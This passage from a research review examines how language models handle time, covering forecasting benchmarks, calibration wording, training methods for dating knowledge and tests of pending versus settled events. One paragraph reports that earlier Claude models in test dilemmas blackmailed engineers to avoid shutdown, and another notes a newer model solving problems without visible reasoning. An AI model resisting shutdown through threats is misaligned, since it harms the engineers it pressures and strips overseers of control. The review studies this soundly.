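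AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI led the main ranking of AI systems, and that its accuracy, like that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The test couldn't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it, and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being more accurate.

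In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The systems and the superforecasters therefore answered different questions at different times, and the benchmark has to adjust statistically for how hard the questions were. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scoring code, points out that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much towards their overall score as their 521 database questions.

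Metaculus avoids an old baseline by having people and bots forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
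| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. It is the better evidence for near-parity because the people and the bots were forecasting at the same time, but it applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

An ordinary chatbot may be less accurate than these systems. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. Removing search from one leading system made its Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test, according to *AI forecasting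 in 2026*. The synthesis also cites a four-year test in which models' accuracy fell as their training data aged, by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones.

These contests also cover only one of the two kinds of doubt, because every question is about something that hasn't been decided when the forecaster answers. A model without search that estimates who won last month's election is also forecasting, but from evidence that stops months before the vote, and these rankings don't measure how well it does that.

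Even so, the results weaken the argument for silence about pending events. When models forecast badly, a developer could reasonably tell them not to guess. But if a model with search can now forecast an election almost as well as a professional, a model that answers "nobody can know" withholds a useful estimate from the user.

### Do the words match the accuracy?

Forecasting contests score numerical probabilities, but chatbots mostly express doubt in words. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, and to use "I think" or "It might be" for a leading guess that could well be wrong. This suits conversation but makes calibration harder to judge, because "I think" could mean 55% or 90%.

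Even the probabilities that models give have needed correction. Metaculus adjusted bots' forecasts with Platt scaling, which uses past results to learn how far a forecaster's probabilities tend to be off and shifts new ones accordingly. The adjustment improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, about as much as the best models on ForecastBench gained in a year, although the questions were different. It could not have helped if the bots had already been well calibrated.

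There is less evidence on how far to trust what models say about their own knowledge, and it is older. When models in the FinDendro test chose "I know this value", GPT-5 was nearly always right, but Llama-3.3-70B was wrong about two times in five, so the same statement was much more reliable from one model than from the other. The test used multiple-choice questions about past facts, and newer models may do better.

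A developer could check whether a model uses "probably" accurately in forecasts by counting how many of the claims it marks with that word come true. If 95% do, the word is too weak, and if 52% do, it's too strong. Until developers publish such figures, a user who has to act on a forecast can ask the model for a percentage, which OpenAI's rule allows.

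## Can models be trained to place themselves in time?

A model can follow every rule about wording and still be wrong if it misjudges how long ago its training ended. A date in the prompt helps, but some prompts don't contain one, and some models have rejected a correct date. Developers could instead try to train models to place themselves in time without one. Researchers have tried something like this at nearly every stage of training, though usually for another purpose, such as recalling the facts of a particular year or testing trading strategies fairly.

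### Putting dates on the training text

Ordinary pre-training mixes text from many years without marking when it was written. Dhingra and colleagues described how a model trained on some passages that place LeBron James on the Cavaliers and others that place him on the Lakers ends up with low confidence in both. They put the year before each passage, as in "year: 2014", so that the model could learn which facts belonged to which year.

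They further trained Google's T5, a model with about 770 million parameters, on news articles from 2010 to 2018, hiding names and dates for it to fill in. They then tested it on statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___". The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Training | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
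|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine separate models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year before each passage | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small but easy to see in individual answers. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, the undated model gave Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the dated model gave David Cameron.

No model predicted any of the facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it carried forward the facts that had stayed the same. As the year in the prompt moved from 2019 towards 2029, its confidence fell fastest for facts that had already changed during the training period. On 86 handwritten statements about the future, it became less confident in later years about things that move often, such as the NBA All-Star Game. Its confidence about things that never move, such as the Space Needle, stayed about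 the same until 2022 and then began to fall too. So dated text alone taught the model roughly which facts go out of date, at least for a few years.

Dhingra and colleagues list as a limitation that the label gives the year of publication, which may not be the year of the events. This could be an advantage for locating a model in time. A 2017 article about a vote planned for 2018 carries the label 2017 and uses the future tense, so the label marks when the article was written, which is Reichenbach's speech time. The harder problem is that no label is later than the training cutoff. A model trained on text up to 2018 was given no text labeled "year: 2026" and has to extrapolate from earlier labels.

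*TiMoE* (2025), a newer design, has the same gap. It combines several expert models trained on different periods, takes a date as input, and switches off the experts trained on later text. It was about 3% more accurate on time-dependent questions than ordinary models of similar size that had the date in their prompts, and it gave fewer outdated answers. But when the date is later than the newest expert's text, no experts are switched off, so June 2026 and June 2027 have the same effect.

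### Leaving out everything after a date

Other researchers have trained models only on text from before a fixed date, mainly for financial backtests. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date left its accuracy on past economic figures almost unchanged, so the safest way to stop a model from using knowledge of 2023 is to train it without any text from 2023.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, filtered by the date Common Crawl downloaded each page. Existing collections of instructions and answers could have leaked later knowledge, so the researchers made new ones for each year. Each answer could use only words from a document of that year, plus connecting words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

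The models then rated 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. When a model's training text ended before the year of the headline, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.28% higher return the next day. The figure was 0.33% for the 2024 model, whose training text covered nearly all the outcomes, so part of its apparent skill was hindsight.

Several similar families exist. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) started with models trained on text up to 1999 and extended them a year at a time to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) added a chat version and described its results as a conservative lower bound on how accurately one can forecast. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) went much further back, with a 7.24-billion-parameter model.

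None of this teaches a model where it is in time. When someone asked the 2024 DatedGPT model what Claude Code was, it invented an answer, even though Anthropic didn't release that product until February 2025. Leaving out later text keeps a model from learning about later events, but doesn't break its habit of answering questions about them. Fine-tuning may have strengthened that habit in DatedGPT, since each question came with an answer taken from its source document.

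The small size of these models also limits what we can infer from their failures. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the DatedGPT models for which Yan and colleagues report results scored between 23.1% and 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing. A model that weak could fail to compare two dates for reasons unrelated to time. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* used up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens and came closer in performance to ordinary models of similar size, but its models are still far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

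Models with old training cutoffs might be more useful for experiments. A researcher with a new way of training a sense of time could apply it to a model whose training data ends in 2013 and check the results against more than a decade of known outcomes, instead of waiting for new events to happen.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen year

Fine-tuning can change which stored answer a model gives. For *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each question with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019.

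They fine-tuned it on answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning any date in the prompt. To bring out knowledge the model already had and avoid teaching it to make things up, they first had it try each question ten times and kept the 5,000 questions on which its attempts came closest to the right answer. On test questions from different Wikipedia pages than the training ones, its score on the 2022 answers rose by up to 62% relative to the untuned model, more than prompting achieved.

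This is a promising way to correct outdated statements, such as naming the previous pope when the training text also covers the new one, but the paper's title implies a broader result. Van Adrichem and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on shifted years moves the stated year much more reliably than the tense year. A model tuned to 2022 is up to date only in 2022, and nobody can tune it to the year in which people will use it, because the answers for that year don't exist yet.

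Another version of the method comes closer to what a model should say. For each question, Zhao and colleagues worked backwards from 2022 until they reached a year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained the model to begin its answer with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year. The date can then vary by subject instead of following a single cutoff, which suits a model whose knowledge of share prices ends two years before its knowledge of news. The model still has to work out how long ago that year was.

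### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest rule for abstention is to train a model to decline every question about events after its stated cutoff. This can keep the model from sharing things it has learned, as may have happened when GPT-4o denied knowing of Biden's meeting with Xi. It also rules out good guesses. Dhingra and colleagues point out that Alaska's capital is unlikely to change in twenty years, though its governor at that point is nearly impossible to predict. The rule also doesn't cover questions that mention no date, such as "Who is the Pope?"

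A developer could adapt Zhao and colleagues' ten attempts to produce better training labels. The model would learn to give the newest answer if it can produce it, to give an older answer with its year if that is all it can produce, and to say that it doesn't know if it can produce neither. This would match refusals to what the model knows, but the labels would be based on the date of training. An answer that needed no warning then may need one a year later, so the model would also have to learn how its answers should change with the date.

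### Small updates after release

Developers could also shorten the period a model has not seen by updating its weights often. Fine-tuning only on new text makes a model forget old facts, so Dhingra and colleagues mixed articles from 2019 with older ones. When the mix was half old and half new, 10,000 more training steps made their model with year labels perform as well as one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The model without year labels also learned the new facts, but got worse on the old ones. The labels apparently keep new facts from overwriting older ones.

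If monthly updates worked as well on today's models, they would shorten the average unseen period from about a year to six weeks. This assumes that each model is released after a one-month delay and replaced a month later. For a court case with a 10% chance of ending each month, the chance that it ended during the unseen period would fall from 72% to 15%.

But the experiment used a small model and a single year of news, and it measured only the recall of names and dates. It did not test whether repeated updates damage a chatbot's other behaviour. A model that is six weeks out of date also won't automatically account for the gap. A developer could at least use an update to teach the model what month it is, even without including any news, and could do so cheaply by swapping in a small add-on to the weights.

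### Rewarding good forecasts

Reinforcement learning can train a model on outcomes it has never read about. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) treated news from after a model's cutoff as future events, so they did not have to wait months for each event to be decided.

One model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 articles from June 2023 to April 2025, and another discarded bad questions and removed hints. Removing hints mattered because over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers. About 52,000 questions remained, or 7% of those written. The paper's example, a similar question from July 2025, asks for the name of Ukraine's next prime minister shortly before parliament was due to vote on the appointment.

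The model being trained, Qwen3-8B, gave a short answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Some prompts included extracts from news articles published at least a month before the outcome. A correct answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² points and a wrong one earned −q², a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Chandak and colleagues added one more point for every correct answer. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely.

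The extra point has a large effect on abstention. Suppose that the model's best guess has a chance p of being right. Under the Brier score alone, the average reward is

p × (2q − q²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²

The average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its actual confidence, and the reward is then p². A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. With the extra point, it scores 0.11. When Chandak and colleagues trained with the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with only about 4% when they added the extra point. A developer who wants a forecaster will prefer the reward with the extra point, but under it any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. The model's doubt then appears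 only in its stated probability, so the product has to show that probability or, as Chandak and colleagues suggest, replace answers below some threshold with "I do not know".

The training worked well for forecasting. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the model answered 33% correctly and had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Its calibration also improved on tests of general knowledge and science, which suggests it learned something about its own reliability, not only about the news. Its forecasts became somewhat more consistent with one another, by 15% on one measure in the detailed results (the main text gives 44%). However, it got worse at giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

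One of the paper's examples suggests that this training does a little to teach a model that an outcome is open, and not only how to guess it. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The original model had an article from May about a tariff on Samsung phones, and it gave South Korea an 85% chance. After training, the model wrote that the articles didn't confirm any July announcement, and it gave China 30%. Both guesses were wrong, since the answer was India, but the trained model no longer treated old news as the result.

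Asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records, the trained model correctly chose Marco Rubio and earned 0.91 points on the Brier score, but its reasoning wrongly placed him in office as Secretary of State in 2024. He took office in January 2025. The reward depends only on the name and the probability, so a model can get it despite being mistaken about when things happened.

The questions also can't teach a model to distinguish a pending event from one settled in the period it hasn't seen. A filter kept only forward-looking questions, so a model isn't penalized for treating every event as undecided. Guessing the outcome is appropriate in both cases, but a user needs to know which case applies.

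Some training labels record a plan as if it were an outcome. One question asks in which month of 2025 Marvel's *Fantastic Four* film would be released, and the answer, July, comes from an article published no later than April. The studio had announced the month, but the film was not out yet. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions from their test set by hand because plans can change, but they did not check the much larger training set that way. Training on these labels rewards a model for treating a schedule as a result, and models already tend to confuse the two.

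### Telling the model about its own situation

A more direct proposal is to write documents for the model's training which explain that its text stops at a certain month, that people will use it for perhaps two years afterwards, and that real news from that time will often look surprising. Pre-training text contains almost none of this. Unlike a system prompt, this training would also help people who call the model through the API.

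The best evidence that such documents could work comes from research on a different problem. In tests with fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs acting well. Blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In their experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also recalled the constitution's content better and invented less when trained on documents than when trained on the same material rewritten as chat. A model's cutoff and likely period of use are similar kinds of facts, so documents may be a good way to teach them too.

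How the examples are written also matters. Training on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests and showed the model behaving well only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the model's reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. By analogy, documents about time should explain why a missing record proves nothing about last month, not just list sentences to repeat.

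In the same results, the trained models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. A model could likewise learn that Claude's knowledge ends in June 2026 and that people use Claude in 2027, but still write as though the current year were 2026. The gap between the stated year and the tense year shows that a fact about the date doesn't necessarily affect everything else a model writes.

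Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less encouraging about this kind of training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This could make doubts about the date harder to notice in a newer model, since users discovered Gemini 3's doubts by reading summaries of its reasoning.

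Neither work tested dates. Together, they suggest that training on documents would probably improve what a model says when asked about its situation, but it is doubtful that this would change how it edits an article or reads a log file. The method takes few enough resources to be worth trying anyway. The documents should avoid predicting particular events, though. The models in *Believe It or Not* absorbed false claims despite clear disclaimers, so a model could also come to remember an invented example of "news from 2027" as fact.

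### A proposal: change only the date

*TIME* (2026) notes that most earlier work treats time as content, such as dated facts to recall or events to put in order. That project trains Qwen3 models to react to cues about time in a dialogue. A developer could go further by training on pairs of examples that differ only in the present date, though this proposal has no experimental results behind it. The table shows three pairs for a model whose training text ends in January 2026. The court case is invented.

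| Question | Earlier date and answer | Later date and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2026 midterms? | 10 August 2026: "Nobody yet. The vote is on 3 November." | 5 December 2026: "The vote was on 3 November, but my training ended before it, so I don't have the result." |
| Has the court ruled? | 10 February 2026: "Probably not. The case was still open in January." | 10 May 2027: "Probably, but I haven't seen a ruling." |
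| Who won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature? | 10 August 2026: "Bob Dylan." | 10 May 2027: "Bob Dylan." |

Nothing but the date distinguishes the two prompts, so a model can't do well by always hedging or by always assuming that the event is over. The developer should reward a pair only when both answers are right. If a model ignores the date and treats an event as still to come with probability q, its chance of getting both answers right is

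q × (1 − q) ≤ 1/4

If each answer were scored separately, the same answers would be right half the time on average. The Nobel pair guards against the opposite fault, where a model becomes less confident in every fact as the date gets later.

A developer can write the labels for scheduled events from the schedule alone, without knowing the outcome. The pairs can therefore use dates in 2027 or 2028 before those years arrive. An election might be postponed, but this is rare enough that the labels are still useful. Unscheduled events are harder to label because somebody has to estimate how quickly courts rule or ministers resign.

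The pairs would also have to include more than direct questions, because a model can state the right year and still use verb tenses that fit another. A model trained only on questions about elections and courts might learn to answer those and change nothing else. Some pairs should ask for a paragraph about the midterms, an edit to a news story or a check of a computer log, where the date the model assumes shows only in its verb tenses or in whether it leaves a correct date unchanged.

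## How can a model's sense of time be tested?

Researchers usually test language models with a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key. This works for settled events such as the 2016 Nobel Prize, but the correct answer to a question about a pending event changes once the event is resolved. In October 2026, the correct answer to "Which party won the 2026 midterms?" was that nobody had won yet. Anyone who used that month's answer key in December would mark the correct answer wrong.

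### Answer keys that expire

One remedy is to keep updating the answer key. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four equal groups. Answers in the first group never change, those in the second change over several years, and those in the third change within about a year. Questions in the fourth group rest on a false premise. The researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. As of October 2024, their FreshLLMs page on GitHub still carried a promise of weekly updates. A question can also move from one group to another. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but the premise would become true if he remarried.

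Updating stored answers by hand is slow, and it doesn't help a researcher who downloads an old copy. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stored answers with small programs that fetch the right answer from a website at the moment of the test. One program looks up whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances "tomorrow". It found none when run on 31 October 2025 and three when run the next day. On the benchmark's 320 Chinese questions, the best models were right about 46% of the time. In one recurring error, a model found a date from 2024 during its research and then reasoned as though that were the present.

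This method works well for temperatures and share prices, which websites publish every day. It is harder to apply to pending events because few websites regularly report that something is still undecided.

Researchers can also replace the questions, as Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) do in *LIVENEWSBENCH* by generating new ones from recent news every quarter. They point out that strong models can answer much of FreshQA without searching, because its questions stay the same and many of its answers change slowly and predictably. But their test excludes any question whose answer might change, so it doesn't cover pending events.

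Chatbots with search now do well on questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 88.1% over 14 days of newly written questions, and about 95% for the best models. Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in every 22 questions, and GPT-5 about one in seven. Because these scores measure how well the products find outcomes that exist, they don't show how the products respond when there is no outcome to find.

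### Tests of facts that change

FreshQA's scoring also makes it a poor test of honesty about time. Vu and colleagues gave credit only for a definite answer. Under their stricter rules, they accepted a warning about the model's cutoff only if the fact had evidently not changed. In April 2023, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. Both models were given the current date but could not search, and their knowledge ended in September 2021. Declining was often the right response, yet it scored the same as a wrong answer. That is reasonable in a test of up-to-date knowledge, but training a model to raise its FreshQA score would teach it to guess.

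Herel and colleagues tested whether models link events to the right month. They collected 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023 and put each one into the sentence "It is [month] [year] and [event]", trying all 24 months. They took the month that made the sentence most probable as the model's answer. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 39.7% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version 34.6%. Because every event was over, a model could get a perfect score even if it could not identify the current date.

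*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to testing how models handle pending events. It tested 15 models on facts about countries, companies, organisations and athletes. Some questions had no answer, such as who was US president in 1712 or who will be president on a day in 2050, and the model had to reply "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that reply for 99% of the future dates, and Llama 3 8B for 2%. But 2050 is so far away that a model can pass without knowing whether it is 2024 or 2026. A question about next month would be a much better test.

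Zhu and colleagues also put misleading passages into the prompt. Passages describing a later state of affairs than the one in the question lowered five models' scores by an average of 48%. Passages describing an earlier state, as an old web page would, lowered them by an average of 18%.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Another group of tests uses questions without a known answer. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, paid people to write 3,437 of them, including 659 about the future, and matched them with a similar number of answerable ones. One example is "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) uses almost the same example, but about "the year 2030". The 2030 question will have an answer in January 2031, while the 10-year question will always be pending because "in 10 years" counts from the day someone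 asks it.

The word "will" in both examples also shows that the event is still to come, so a model can recognise such questions by their grammar without comparing two dates.

Amayuelas and colleagues scored models with F1, a measure that combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model expresses doubt. Precision is the share of the model's doubtful answers where doubt was appropriate.

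F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.76. Fine-tuning on the questions raised one Llama 2 chat model's F1 from 0.55 to 0.79 but slightly lowered its accuracy on answerable questions. These scores are less impressive than they look because half the questions are unanswerable, so a model that expressed doubt about everything would have an F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

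The largest collection is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions and tested 20 models. It includes the future questions from Amayuelas and colleagues and a separate "stale" class for answers that may have changed since training. Models did well on questions with unknown answers and struggled with the other kinds. The best average recall was 71%, for Qwen 2.5 32B. A version of that model trained further in step-by-step reasoning reached only 43%. Reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer.

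All of these models are now old, and the stale class has a flaw that would affect newer ones too. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for changed answers by comparing the FreshQA keys from 28 October and 18 December 2024, and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer differed. But Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models they tested, has a stated cutoff of December 2023. If an answer changed in June 2024, both keys contain the new answer, so the question counts as answerable. Llama would lose marks for sensibly saying that its information might be out of date.

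The test also treats quite different answers alike. The AI model that grades the answers is instructed to count an approximate answer with a warning about the cutoff as an abstention, so "Anna Berg was the minister in January and probably still is" would score the same as "I can't say who the minister is".

### Pretending that it is an earlier date

Questions about unresolved events stop being usable once the events resolve, so a researcher might instead choose a settled event and tell the model that it hasn't happened yet. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models this way on 2,789 items in *ExAnte*. They asked for share prices a year after the pretended date, the dates of unexpected events, facts about Wikipedia topics, and notable research papers. For the prices and events, they first checked that the model could recall the answer when it wasn't given a pretended date. They then counted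 how often the model used knowledge from after the pretended date, which they call leakage.

The table shows leakage for the unexpected events when the prompt gave a pretended date but no further instructions.

| Model | Pretended date one week before the event | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 34% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 35% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 97% | 86% |

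Telling the models not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leakage to 38% at one week and 4% at one year, but barely changed Gemini's at one week or one month. On share prices, the instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' grew from $72 to $491, so it avoided leakage partly by making much worse predictions.

These results matter for financial backtests, but they don't show how a model would handle a pending event. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept only prices and events that the model remembered, so their test measures whether a model can set aside an answer it has. A pending event has no outcome to remember, so a model could fail this test and still recognise that the 2028 election is undecided.

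The training text also differs, because most text about a finished event was written afterwards, in the past tense. For a pending event, the model has read only previews, odds and forecasts, which probably lead it to treat the event as settled. A test that sets a pretended date before a finished event therefore leaves out the likely cause of the error.

A question can also reveal that the event it asks about has happened. One example in *ExAnte* sets the date to 28 January 2012 and asks on which day the cruise ship Costa Concordia hit the Italian coast, killing 32 people. A model can't reply that this hasn't happened without contradicting the question. The example is also faulty because the ship ran aground on 13 January, two weeks before the assumed date, so the correct answer would be scored as leakage.

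Using models whose training text really ends in an earlier year would avoid the problem of a model remembering later events, but existing models of this kind are far weaker than commercial assistants.

None of these tests covers all three cases well.

| Test | Size | Newest score found | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, by Vu and colleagues | 600 questions | 46.4% (best model in April 2023, no search, lenient scoring) | Settled, before or after the cutoff |
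| Event dating, by Herel and colleagues | 1,150 events | 39.7% (Llama 3.1 70B) | Settled before the cutoff |
| *EvolveBench*, by Zhu and colleagues | Ten subtasks | 79.4% average (GPT-4o) | Mostly settled before the cutoff, with some questions about 2050 |
| *ExAnte*, by Liu and colleagues | 2,789 items | 12–67% leakage on events (GPT-4o) | Settled before the cutoff |
| Unanswerable questions, by Amayuelas and colleagues | 6,884 questions, 659 about the future | F1 of 0.79 (fine-tuned Llama 2) | Pending |
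| *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues | Over 35,000 questions | 71% average recall (Qwen 2.5 32B) | Pending, and settled after the cutoff |

### How forecasting tests leak the answer

Forecasting contests use pending events. Paleka and colleagues describe the gold standard as asking about unresolved events, waiting for the outcomes and then scoring the predictions. Waiting can take months or years, so many researchers instead ask about past events and try to keep the outcomes from the model.

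The choice of questions can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. The same thing happens when a researcher collects only resolved questions, including some whose deadlines haven't passed. In one dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

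Writing questions from later news introduces another bias. Suppose a company closed in early 2025. In 2024 a forecaster could reasonably have asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. Someone writing questions from 2025 news is unlikely to think of that question, because newspapers soon stop covering a company that has closed. The resulting test has too few questions about companies that failed.

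Search engines also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues found that an engine restricted to old pages still returns some that publishers have since updated, and probably ranks the rest using newer knowledge. Removing pages that mention later events only partly helps, because some get through and the filter may remove an updated page whose original version would have misled the forecaster. Losing that page makes the forecaster look better than it is. It is safer to save pages at the time and search them with simple word matching or older software.

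Even a fair forecasting test can reward a model for treating an unresolved event as settled. In September 2024, a forecaster that assumed one presidential candidate would win, and answered questions about 2025 accordingly, had about an even chance of beating every careful rival and would otherwise have done very badly. When many models are ranked, the top one may simply have bet on the right candidate. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a different starting date for each.

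Even without leaks, a good Brier score doesn't show whether a model would have identified on its own that the question was open, because the prompt usually makes this clear.

### A proposed test

The following design is an untested proposal. It would use 300 events: 100 whose outcomes are in the model's training data, 100 settled between its training cutoff and the test, and 100 still pending. For a test on 5 December 2026 of a model with a June 2026 cutoff, the three groups could include, respectively, the 2016 Nobel Prize, the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election.

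A tester can't tell from dates alone which events a model's knowledge covers, because that knowledge ends at different times for different subjects and often doesn't match the model's own account of it. The tester should therefore ask the model about each event beforehand. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle evidence that conflicts with their knowledge, first checks which of 3,629 items a model can answer without help.

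The scheduled events should come from calendars published before the cutoff, so that the tester doesn't choose them by their outcomes. Some should be events that the organisers later postponed or cancelled. Otherwise, a model could do well by assuming that everything on a calendar takes place.

The tester would ask about each event once with no date in the prompt, once with the true date and once with a later date. The table gives the right answers for a model without search.

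| Date in the prompt | 2016 Nobel Prize | 2026 midterms | 2028 presidential election |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Bob Dylan won." | "The vote was due on 3 November 2026. If that has passed, I don't have the result." | "The vote is due on 7 November 2028. If that has passed, I don't have the result." |
| 5 December 2026 | "Bob Dylan won." | "The vote has taken place, but I don't have the result." | "Nobody has won yet." |
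| 5 December 2028 | "Bob Dylan won." | "The vote has taken place, but I don't have the result." | "The vote should have taken place, but I don't have the result." |

Telling the model a false later date avoids the main problem with a false earlier one, which is that the model has to set aside an outcome it already knows. This test works only for scheduled events, because the right answer is based on the calendar.

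The tester should also run every question with search switched on. The model should then find the midterm result but still not name a winner for 2028. When the prompt gives no date, this version also tests whether the model works out the date from the pages it finds. The later date causes a problem here because the newest pages would be two years older than the supposed present, and a careful model might rightly treat the date as doubtful. The tester should score those answers separately.

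The tense of a direct question should not reveal whether the event has happened. Half of the questions could use the past tense and half the future, regardless of the event, so that the model sometimes has to answer "Who will win the 2026 midterms?" in December 2026, after the election.

The other half of the test would use tasks in which time is incidental, such as shortening a leaflet that reads "Voters will choose a new House on 3 November" or planning a week's work for a campaign volunteer. *Before You Continue* (2026) has a similar condition, which tests whether time information earlier in a conversation changes a model's advice on a request that doesn't mention it.

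*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) examines conversations that resume after the date of a scheduled event has passed. Advice on preparing is then useless, but the model still doesn't know how the event went. The researchers score the model's reasoning and its final advice separately. The proposed test should do the same where the reasoning is visible, because a model may notice that the date has passed and still tell the user to prepare.

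With three dates, search on or off, and two kinds of task, each event needs 12 answers, which makes 3,600 in total. The tester should collect them within a few days and record each answer's date. At the end, the tester should check the pending events again and remove from that group any that have since been settled.

A question about an unresolved event can go into the unseen group, which holds questions whose answers the model hasn't seen. The tester can then ask the same model again after the outcome is known and compare the two answers. This requires the same weights both times, so it won't work if the developer has replaced the model. The questions should also stay private, as those in *LLMLagBench* do, or they may end up in the training text of later models.

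### Four scores

The test needs separate scores for the different errors:

- False settlement rate: the share of pending events for which the model states an outcome as fact.
- False denial rate: the share of events that took place in the unseen period which the model says did not happen or have not happened yet.
- Needless hedging rate: the share of known, settled facts that the model withholds or casts doubt on.
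- Tense agreement: the share of verbs about an event whose tense fits the order of the event and the present date.

A forecast presented as a forecast doesn't count as a false settlement, and "I have no record of it" doesn't count as a false denial. For the version with a later date, the tester should treat that date as the present. When the prompt has no date, a conditional answer is correct for both the unseen and the pending events.

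The first three scores don't catch a model that names a candidate as the winner of an election in its unseen period because that candidate was ahead in the polls. The election is settled, so this isn't a false settlement, and the model hasn't denied anything. The tester should count such unsupported results separately, including those that happen to be right.

Suppose that two models answer direct questions about the 300 events, and that all 100 events in the unseen period took place. Both models are given the true date and can't search. The first always replies that it can't be sure. The second never hedges. It answers all 100 known questions correctly, but it can't tell the other two groups apart. It says that 60 events in each group are still to come and states an outcome for the other 40. Of the 40 outcomes it states for the unseen period, 20 are right by luck. Each of the second model's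 answers contains one verb that places the event in time.

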